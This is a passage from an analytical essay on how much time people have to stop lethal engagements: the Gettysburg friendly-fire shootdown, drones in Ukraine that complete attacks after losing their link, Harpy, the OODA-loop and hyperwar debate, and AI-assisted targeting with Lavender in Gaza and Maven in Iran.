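Giving and carrying out an order also takes time. Suppose the lawyer needs 10 seconds to report the friendly symbol, the battle watch captain needs 20 to decide, and the cruiser's crew needs 15 to hear and carry out the order. If the lawyer notices the symbol at the first launch, the order takes effect 45 seconds later, too late to save the first jet but 15 seconds before the second launch. If the explosion is the first clear warning, the order takes effect 70 seconds after the first launch, when the second missile is already flying.

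The margin is uncertain because the published times are given only to the minute. The launches could have been much less than 60 seconds apart, in which case even the quicker order would have come too late to prevent the second launch.

After the second launch, only a "hold fire" order could have helped the second jet. In American air defence, "cease fire" generally stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also covers missiles in flight, if the crew can still stop them.

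Accounts differ on whether anyone stopped that missile. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times also says it deactivated. The jet's crew described only a missile that chased them, burned out, flew past and hit the water. These accounts can both be true. The missile's fuse can set off the warhead near a target without touching it, so the lack of an explosion close to the jet is consistent with someone having disabled the missile, but the fuse may also not have triggered. If Gettysburg's crew did disable it, they reacted within seconds and without an order from the battle watch captain.

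The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, and no published account explains why. Someone may have recognised the aircraft or heard the radio calls, but there is no evidence that an order from the carrier prevented the shot.

Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to Business Insider, but a malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it.

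### Why the investigators called it preventable

The best time to save both jets was before the first launch. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their explanation that these people failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake and persisting until someone responds.

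Eyer writes that people on the carrier knew the jet was friendly, and that at least one of them announced it on the air defence radio circuit, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it. TWZ likewise reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It is hard to know which. Better training might help if they ignored the calls, but if they never heard them over the noise, the group needed a clearer way to send a stop order, such as a dedicated circuit or an alarm on the captain's console.

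The captain probably had time to ask the carrier by radio whether all its aircraft were back. A cruise missile flying at 306 metres a second covers ten nautical miles in about 60 seconds. If an interceptor had to meet it at least three kilometres from the ship, the captain would have had roughly 45 seconds to launch once the missile was ten nautical miles away. But waiting that long would have left little or no chance of a second shot if the first interceptor missed, and the captain had spent the evening defending the group against real missiles.

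The investigators judged the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

This is much harsher than the 1988 inquiry's finding that Captain Rogers of Vincennes had acted prudently. One reason is that the Gettysburg investigators considered more than the last minute. According to TWZ, they held that the captain could have understood the ship's equipment faults and the crew's weaknesses beforehand and done something about them. That seems a fairer basis for criticism than expecting him to recognize within seconds that the picture was false. The IFF and Link 16 problems had gone on for weeks, long enough to tell every watch team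 not to treat a missing label as evidence of an enemy.

But the watch team could only act on faults it knew about, and TWZ reports that information about the failures did not properly reach senior officers. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that people throughout the chain of command relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trusted their displays in a similar way.

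Gettysburg's crew had also had little practice with the aircraft they were protecting. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. An exercise for the whole group had shrunk from ten days to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that two days left no chance to discover that something did not work and try it another way, so the group could only tick off each exercise and move to the next.

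This lack of practice left the crew with less slack long before the engagement. A crew that has often watched the same jets return to the same carrier knows whom to ask and is more likely to recognise them without a label. The investigators could not measure how much more training would have helped, and a well-practised crew with broken IFF might still have made the mistake. But their finding that the shootdown "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels" does not depend on any single remedy.

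The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in to prevent the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, blamed himself for failing to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw and to back each other up.

Hodges left command in January 2025. Marine Corps Times says the Navy "relieved" him, which can mean either dismissal or routine replacement. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy has not published the punishments, but a senior official quoted in Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said they could range from making a sailor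 requalify for a watch position to proceedings under military law.

Eyer had predicted that the Navy would focus blame on one captain and leave larger problems unaddressed. Wikoff's admission and the criticism of the admiral count against that prediction, but the redactions make it hard to judge further. Investigators did find that the aircrew were upset about a lack of accountability and of action to prevent another shootdown. The pilot of the destroyed jet had shared an account of the shootdown with squadron mates, and a third party posted it on social media, according to Marine Corps Times.

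### A fault on more than one ship

Gettysburg's IFF display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes did not show Mode 5 replies at all. These faults came and went, so a successful test in the afternoon would have been weak evidence that the system still worked at night.

A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy had found Aegis software faults that created risks for their crews. The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting the Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown and has started 15 training initiatives.

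Eyer says the software on Gettysburg arrived with known faults that nobody disclosed to the crew. He accepts that crews do not need to hear about every trivial defect, but he thinks engineers rushed this version and that three of its faults delayed IFF replies, electronic warfare reports and the aircraft's own position messages. If so, the three sources were not independent, because the same computer was delaying all of them. A crew that did not know this might reasonably treat the absence of all three as strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

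A software fault shared by many ships is more dangerous than a loose cable on one of them because it can affect them all. Scharre gives the same reason for adding up the damage potential of identical weapons. A shared fault is also easier to correct on every ship once engineers have found it. The Navy's spending suggests that it accepted the software was part of the problem, though its published summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only training, backup and cohesion.

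### Four more American jets

American forces also lost aircraft to friendly fire early in the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The published reports do not explain how the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets or how long they had to decide.

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. An uncrewed boat reportedly carried the pilot to safety. The US military at first treated the loss as a likely Iranian missile attack (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran denied this and, citing data from its air defences, said another F-16 had fired the missile.

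Two days later, US Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". An anonymous American official told Toropin that US forces had fired on the jet. The investigation continues, and Central Command has not identified the other aircraft or disclosed whether it fired. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

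The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks, just as the Gettysburg shootdown followed Houthi ones, but this does not show that the causes were similar. No report attributes the loss of the F-15Es or the F-16 to an automatic mode, a data-link fault or AI-assisted target selection.

The mistaken first explanation for the F-16's loss posed a different danger because, as Lee points out, it may have increased the pressure on President Trump to respond with force. There were two days to correct the attribution before any such response, far more slack than the pilot had.

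On the day of Central Command's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". His reason, quoted in Frank's *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, was that there is "nothing 'friendly'" about such incidents. The new term covers attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces, so it is narrower than "unintended engagement", which also includes mistaken attacks on civilians. It is also slightly misleading when applied to Gettysburg, because the crew aimed at the tracks they meant to hit but had misidentified them.

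## Attack drones that finish the attack after losing contact

The pilot of a small attack drone usually has longer to study a target than the crew of a ship under missile attack, who may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. But the pilot may lose contact with the drone before it reaches the target. Radio jamming has made this so common in Ukraine that both sides now use some drones that a person aims and onboard software guides over the last stretch. Once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if the situation near the target changes.

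Any weakness in that arrangement could affect many attacks. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has estimated that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

A typical attack drone in this war is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. The pilot watches its camera feed and steers it into the target by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, which can cut off the video, the controls or both.

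Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of soldiers, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. She reports that Russian forces use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and larger equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block their signals. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, which makes a moving target hard to hit.

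A portable jammer cuts the link between pilot and drone during the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. Software aboard the drone can steer without that link. Ukrainian developers began working on such software in mid-2023, according to the journalist David Axe, and Russia introduced its Lancet-3 drone with a similar function later that year.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones sent against a suspected Russian drone team in warehouses there. On the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa's navigator checked the building against a digital map, and Lipa flipped a switch to give the drone control. The drone lost its link on the way down but kept going and hit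 the building. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt.

An alternative to onboard guidance is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. The drone has no radio signal to jam, and the pilot keeps control to the end. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that both armies had turned to these drones because onboard guidance was not working well enough. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

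### From the pilot's control to the software's

CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software then steers the drone towards the selected point without further help. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. When the link fails, the pilot can no longer correct the drone's course or call off the attack.

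Within one flight, the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target, on the loop while the link lasts, and out of the loop once it is lost. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not capture this change because it depends on whether a person selected the target, not on whether anyone can still call off the attack.

The New York Times watched a test of Underdog, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car and took back control just before it would have hit. He then turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the screen briefly gave him the option of locking on to the van. Like the Phalanx gun, the module did not check whose vehicle it was aiming at. If the pilot mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, the software will follow it.

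### How old the decision is at impact

Suppose a pilot locks on to a target from 2,000 metres, the range NORDA's software had reached by summer 2025. The drone flies at 99 kilometres an hour (27.5 metres a second), which StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) gives as the cruising speed of Hornet, a Ukrainian drone with onboard guidance. It takes 73 seconds to arrive. If the signal delay is three seconds, the picture the pilot used to approve the attack was already three seconds old, so it is 76 seconds old at impact.

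age of the view at impact = distance at lock-on ÷ speed + signal delay

| Distance at lock-on | Age at impact | Distance a person can walk in that time | Distance a car can drive at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 18 s | 25 m | 240 m |
| 1,000 m | 39 s | 55 m | 550 m |
| 2,000 m | 76 s | 105 m | 1,050 m |
| 3,000 m | 112 s | 155 m | 1,550 m |

In 76 seconds, a civilian who was outside the picture can walk up to the target, soldiers can climb out of a vehicle and surrender, or an ambulance can stop beside the target. If the target is a truck driving away at 10 metres a second, the drone closes on it at 17.5 metres a second and needs 114 seconds to catch it. By then the truck has travelled more than a kilometre and may be in a village. A faster drone would shorten these times.

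How much this matters depends on when the link fails. If it fails at lock-on, the pilot cannot act on anything that happens in those 76 seconds. If the link lasts until the drone is 300 metres from the target, at the edge of a portable jammer's range, the drone is 11 seconds from impact. If the signal delay is three seconds and the pilot takes two to react, the pilot could still call off the attack because of something that happened as late as 16 seconds before impact.

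Against a portable jammer, the pilot could lock on just outside the jammed area instead of from two kilometres away. This would still defeat the jammer, and much less time would pass between the pilot's decision and the strike. But the pilot may not know where the jamming starts, and waiting too long means losing the drone. A wide-area jammer or a hill in the way may also force the pilot to lock on early.

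### Harpy and approval by area

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle before it strikes. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains that circling gives the operator time to decide when and what to hit. Loitering adds slack to the engagement when someone is watching through the camera.

Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone in Scharre's comparison, patrols an assigned area and attacks any hostile radar switched on nearby, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. Its maker, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in a sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025). The operators choose the area and the kind of target, but never see the particular radar it hits.

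StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) gives a maximum endurance of six hours for the original Harpy and nine for a newer version, both well above Scharre's figure. Six hours after launch, a Harpy could strike a radar that was not in the area when operators launched it. That delay is nearly 300 times the 76 seconds in the drone example. In that time, their own troops might have captured the position, or the enemy might have parked the radar beside a hospital. Limiting the weapon's search time and area would reduce this risk.

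Harpy attacks air defence radars, which give off a distinctive signal and which civilians seldom operate, so approving all such radars as targets is less dangerous than approving all trucks would be. But the signal does not reveal who is standing next to the radar, and it may not reveal who owns it, since opposing forces can use similar equipment. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed air defence radars.

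A later model, the Mini Harpy, combines radar homing with a camera that lets an operator guide it, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. This can restore human judgement at the end of the attack, but only if the communications link still works.

### Small drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that the drone itself then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

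Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting. Drones from the attacks on the city had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The software was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and the types of target it had learned to recognise. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the published pictures do not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians.

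The evidence that nobody was steering the drone seems good, but it is much less clear that automatic target selection caused the deaths. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached its target. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and a human pilot might well have killed civilians there too. But without a link, nobody could have called off the attack after launch.

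Earlier reports describe similar weapons. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert cited by Stepanenko said Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar during a test around mid-2024.

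AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, argues that an attacker can tolerate errors when drones are cheap. Even if the software is wrong 25 percent of the time, the attacker can compensate by launching more drones, but the errors still harm people near the wrong targets.

### How common onboard guidance is and how often it hits

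Onboard guidance was rare in 2024. CSIS found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about half a percent of the nearly two million under contract. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software typically took over for only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. In June 2025, Stepanenko judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

It spread quickly after that. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units, according to The New York Times, though drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. In July 2026, Axe's newsletter, Trench Art, described AI guidance as widespread on Ukraine's short-range drones and said it had reached longer-range ones that year. Pilots still generally choose the targets. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that human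 operators retained control over lethal decisions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report on how jamming is driving the use of AI drones, says pilots still fly them by hand until the last part of the attack.

Frontline operators told CSIS that small, manually flown drones typically succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions, and that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent. Interviewees from military organisations and companies put the rate at 70 to 80 percent for drones with onboard guidance.

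These are estimates from people who use or sell the drones, not results from a controlled trial. CSIS also says that guided drones need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This is hardly separate evidence, because a drone with a 12 percent chance of hitting needs about eight attempts on average, and one with a 75 percent chance needs 1.3.

The success rate also depends on whether the count starts at launch or at lock-on. If crews launch 100 drones, 40 fail before lock-on and 48 of the remaining 60 hit, the success rate is 80 percent from lock-on but 48 percent from launch. The difference could be large in practice. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko said in May 2025 that crews struggled to get quadcopters with this software close enough to a target.

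The same manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said the drones had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Other companies make much stronger claims. ZIR System told CSIS that its software locks on from one kilometre, works without a pilot up to three kilometres away and can hit vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour. Technicians who work with such weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. These accounts could all be right if the software mainly helps average pilots and attacks made through jamming, while an expert with a clear signal still does better by hand.

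Stepanenko describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Such errors are probably more common than the known cases suggest, because the pilot loses the video when a jammer cuts the link, and the explosion destroys much of the other evidence. At Borysivka, the crew saw the result only because a second drone was filming.

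### Fewer misses and an older decision

Onboard guidance helps drones kill, but it can also protect people. Without it, a drone that loses contact may crash with live explosives aboard. By CSIS's figures, for every manually flown drone that hits its target, seven or eight do not. Better guidance would reduce the number of failures, which matters most near homes. Fewer attempts would also give the enemy less time to find the pilots, who have become prime targets.

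The main objection is that the pilot approved an attack on what was visible at lock-on, and the situation may have changed since then. A programmer could make the drone abandon its attack whenever it loses the link, but then any jammer that cut the link could stop the attack, which the drone is designed to prevent.

For a drone attacking a fixed position, supporters can fairly reply that older weapons have the same problem. An artillery shell may spend a minute in the air, and nobody can recall it. Kramer reports that some experts even want to require AI in future weapons, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot react to what is below it. The comparison is weaker for a moving target, because a locked-on drone would follow a truck from an empty road into a crowded market, which a shell aimed at the road would not do.

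The objection is therefore weaker for a bomber parked on a military airfield, which is likely to be the same target a minute later, than for a person in a city street, who may not be. When Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 smuggled drones on 1 June 2025, software took over after some drones lost contact with their pilots, according to Ukrainian security agents cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

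A fresh decision can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. He still opposes leaving such decisions to machines, because in close combat a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. A pilot with a working link can keep watching until the figure's purpose becomes clearer.

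Manufacturers are enabling drones to lock on to targets from further away. NORDA's early modules guided a drone for 400 metres. At Hornet's cruising speed, the increase to 2,000 metres adds 58 seconds between the pilot's decision and impact. Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that it eventually wants pilots only to launch a drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone to complete the mission in radio silence. The pilot would then approve the attack before seeing the target, as Harpy's operators do. A fibre-optic drone gives the pilot a live view until impact, but its cable can snag or break and limits how far it can fly.

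## Boyd's decision loop and the dispute over speed

In Ukraine, drones finish attacks alone because jammers cut them off from their pilots. Many military writers want to shrink the human part of the engagement loop more generally, because they expect the faster side to win. They usually cite John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Boyd recommended speed mainly as a way to confuse an opponent, and his argument fits some loops much better than others.

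### What Boyd wanted speed for

Boyd was a fighter pilot, and "Patterns of Conflict", the longest briefing in his *Discourse*, starts from air combat. It calls for a fighter that can both gain and lose energy faster than its opponent. A pilot who slows down abruptly can make a pursuer overshoot. Boyd drew the general lesson that, to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's loop.

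His reason was psychological. Rapid, irregular changes make a side's actions hard to interpret, so the opponent cannot form a mental picture that fits them and overreacts or underreacts. Boyd wanted a side to stretch out its opponent's time as well as compress its own, partly by obscuring what the opponent observed. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, adds that "rapidity" for Boyd included knowing when to slow down.

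Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a 1987 briefing that two former colleagues re-edited in 2026, calls orientation "the most important part" of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. The crew of the *Vincennes* may be an example. They expected an attack and reported that a climbing airliner was diving, and going through the loop faster would only have made them repeat the mistake sooner.

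According to the blog post *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but still described the four steps as a simple sequence in 1989. He drew the full diagram later, with several paths through the steps. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", and the results of both feed back into observation. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation directly to observation and to action. People's expectations therefore influence where they look, and a practised person can act without first making a formal decision.

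That second arrow offers a way to act quickly without rushing any of the steps. People who have trained together and share an understanding of a situation need fewer messages and explicit decisions. Boyd complained that after failures such as the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, the American military had responded with more sensors, computers and displays. He also warned that speed without harmony leads to confusion and eventually chaos. One of his examples was Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the 1967 war, who listened in on his subordinates' radio networks and once corrected an "entirely false" impression forming at another headquarters. The admiral's staff near the Gettysburg had a similar opportunity but did not use it in time.

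*Speed versus Quickness*, a post on the same blog, describes a hypothetical contest in which side B has inherently faster loops, but side A can see how B understands the situation while B cannot see how A does. A therefore controls the pace. The post acknowledges that B's speed might win back the initiative if A fails to press its advantage. Because the example assumes that A understands more, it shows that a slower side can win, but not how often.

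The armed forces left out much of this when they adopted the idea. In *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, Polk, an Army officer, found that most of the American services put only the four-step model into their doctrine, and that the Marine Corps was the exception.

Boyd's theory also assumes an opponent with a mind. A ship can distort what an incoming missile observes, as the Missouri did with chaff, but it cannot make the missile doubt itself or panic. Against a missile, only the time available to respond matters, so the case for automating that response does not depend on his theory.

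### The hyperwar argument

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, made the best-known case for automating the whole loop in a 2017 article, "On Hyperwar", and repeated it in a later book. They define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so each cycle becomes nearly instantaneous. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, carry out and adapt the operation, making thousands of smaller decisions without further human input.

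Part of their argument is that people decide slowly, tire and lose concentration, whereas anyone can copy software cheaply and run as many copies as the work requires. To show that tired experts make mistakes, they cite a finding about hungry judges that other researchers have disputed. The Patriot crews would have been a better example, since watching for a rare event for hours is known to wear down attention.

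Their other main point, about coordination, is that a small force can beat a larger one if it gathers at one place before the enemy can send reinforcements there. Machines could bring many sensors and weapons together for an attack and disperse them again before a human staff works out what is happening.

A human check can therefore become a handicap. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that with too much human control "we'll suffer at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops". In the same answer, he warned that too little control too soon would put safety at risk. He thought people should decide whether to start a war, and that a human might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in smaller conflicts. Allen and Husain (2021) also called for safer and more explainable systems in *AI Will Change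 War*. Husain had a commercial interest in military AI, but his position was more cautious than the word "hyperwar" suggests.

Official documents tend to use the terms "decision advantage" and "decision dominance". In its 2022 *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy*, the Department of Defense says the force should use automation and AI to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) presents a hypothetical commander for whom one delayed decision leads to deaths. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, still start from Boyd, though they describe advantage as deciding more skilfully as well as faster.

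The second part of that work, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, proposes that humans supervise the whole cycle, in effect moving them from in the loop to on it. At present, machines do the work at the beginning and end of the cycle, and humans exercise judgement in between. The change could work for a staff planning tomorrow's strikes, because a supervisor would have time to examine a sample of the machine's choices and cancel the bad ones, but a supervisor could do almost nothing during a two-second burst from a Phalanx gun.

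A human check is too slow when a close-in gun faces a fast missile, and navies accepted this more than 40 years ago, when they gave such guns an automatic mode. The hyperwar proposal is new only in applying the same reasoning to decision loops that last hours or days.

### Why a two-hour check begins to look slow

An invented example shows how the pressure builds in a longer loop. A staff needs 48 hours to find and analyse a target, a person needs two hours to check the result, and the mission takes four hours to prepare and fly. AI then cuts the analysis to a minute.

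| | Before AI | With AI analysis | With AI analysis and no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and analysing | 48 h | 1 min | 1 min |
| Human check | 2 h | 2 h | None |
| Preparing and flying | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| Total | 54 h | About 6 h | About 4 h |
| Check as a share of the total | 4% | 33% | None |

The check takes as long as it did before, but it now makes up a third of the process instead of a small part, so anyone looking for more time to save will notice it. Dropping it would save two hours, which could matter if the target is a missile launcher about to move but would gain the staff very little if the target is a bridge.

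The staff could also use some of the saved time for a better review. Doubling the review to four hours would bring the total to eight, still 46 hours less than before. AI can therefore add slack to a planning loop if commanders keep some of the time it frees.

### Which loop the critics have in mind

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI cannot reliably replace, or even assist, people in understanding a strategic situation. He also doubts that militaries can contain the effects of automation by limiting it to low-level decisions, because small tactical decisions can have strategic consequences, and a machine's analysis becomes hard to separate from human judgement when commanders act on its predictions.

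His subject is command in a war or crisis, which takes hours, days or longer. He accepts that automation is generally an asset when the information is good and the judgement is precise and fairly predictable. Firing a gun at one fast missile over open sea comes close to meeting those conditions, but a staff's decision about whether a particular man is a fighter does not.

Johnson's claim about what machines can never do is the weaker part of his case, because AI has improved considerably since 2022. His point about blurring does not depend on that claim, since commanders will rely more on a machine's analysis as it improves. He also describes AI algorithms as tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, but tight coupling is a property of the system that uses the algorithm. The same image-recognition software can serve an analyst who has a week or an interceptor that has seconds, and only the second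 system is tightly coupled.

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, published a different criticism by an outside analyst. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that speed is a poor measure of success because the quality and timing of a decision also matter. A side that rushes through its own loop may lose track of what the opponent is doing, when it could have waited for the moment of greatest advantage. Even Phalanx, a very fast weapon, waits for its best chance of a hit.

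Daniels also doubts that a model of two pilots in a duel can describe a whole military, in which many people run connected loops at different speeds. The Gettysburg shootdown seems to support him, because a late change in the jets' tasks had already surprised the cruiser's captain. Faster planning would not have helped his crew and might have left them further behind. Daniels's remarks about the limits of image recognition, however, describe the technology of 2021 and are now outdated.

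Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, concentrates on the orientation step. He expects that handing it to opaque algorithms trained on past data will produce brittle systems, which work well in controlled conditions but fail when an enemy surprises or deceives them. An enemy could feed false data to the software and mislead everyone who relies on it. Raska calls the resulting confusion a "digital fog of war", in which people have plenty of data but cannot tell how the machine reached its conclusion.

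One of his interviewees, an expert on military AI, described a circular problem in which staffs aim their sensors based on past analysis, and analyse what they already believe they need to know. For example, if software marks a neighbourhood as suspicious, drones watch it more closely and record more activity there. The software may then treat the extra recordings as confirmation, although they came from the closer watching. A faster loop would build this false confidence sooner.

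Raska's criticism applies to both kinds of loop, but in different ways. In a Patriot battery, programmers had done much of the orienting years earlier, when they wrote the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. Engineers have time to examine these criteria and should do so, because the crew cannot during an engagement. In a planning system, the software keeps interpreting new data, so staff must be able to question its results from day to day. Raska wants commanders to be able to examine and override those results.

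He says less about how often people misjudge a situation without AI. On the Vincennes, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. A fair test would compare the machine, the human staff and the two together on the same cases, including cases of deliberate deception.

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a September 2026 commentary by Ved Shinde, stresses the human ability to see a situation from the opponent's side and step back from disaster. This is a good reason to keep people in charge during a crisis between states, when they may have days to think, but it has no bearing on a gun shooting at a missile. Shinde also writes that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without sacrificing analytical judgement, but gives no evidence that judgement is preserved.

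### Twenty seconds in Gaza

AI-assisted targeting is a practical test of the dispute over speed. The software proposes targets and a person approves them, usually long before a weapon is in the air.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said a sample check had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time.

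The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that its systems only helped analysts compile information, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from the testimony of unnamed officers, not from a measurement or an inquiry, and it may not hold for every unit or every stage of the war.

If the officers are right, their check could not reliably catch misidentified targets. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 people were misidentified. Confirming that a target is male would catch the women among them but would not distinguish a fighter from a civilian man with a similar name or phone history.

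The workload did not force reviewers to spend only 20 seconds on each person either. At that rate, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 50 people working eight-hour days could finish in about 46 days. Qualified analysts may have been scarce, and their commanders wanted targets quickly. But longer reviews were physically possible, because the people on the list did not require a decision within seconds, as a missile about to hit a ship does.

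Some of the officers also described long gaps later in the process. A tracking system would report that a man had entered his home, but the bomb might fall hours later, after he had left but while his family was still inside. In such cases the army had saved minutes deciding whether the man was a target, then relied on an old observation of his location. Checking the home again just before the strike would have protected more people than approving the target faster.

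### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran and the school in Minab

The United States opened its war with Iran in February 2026. On 14 May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) added that the software had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours.

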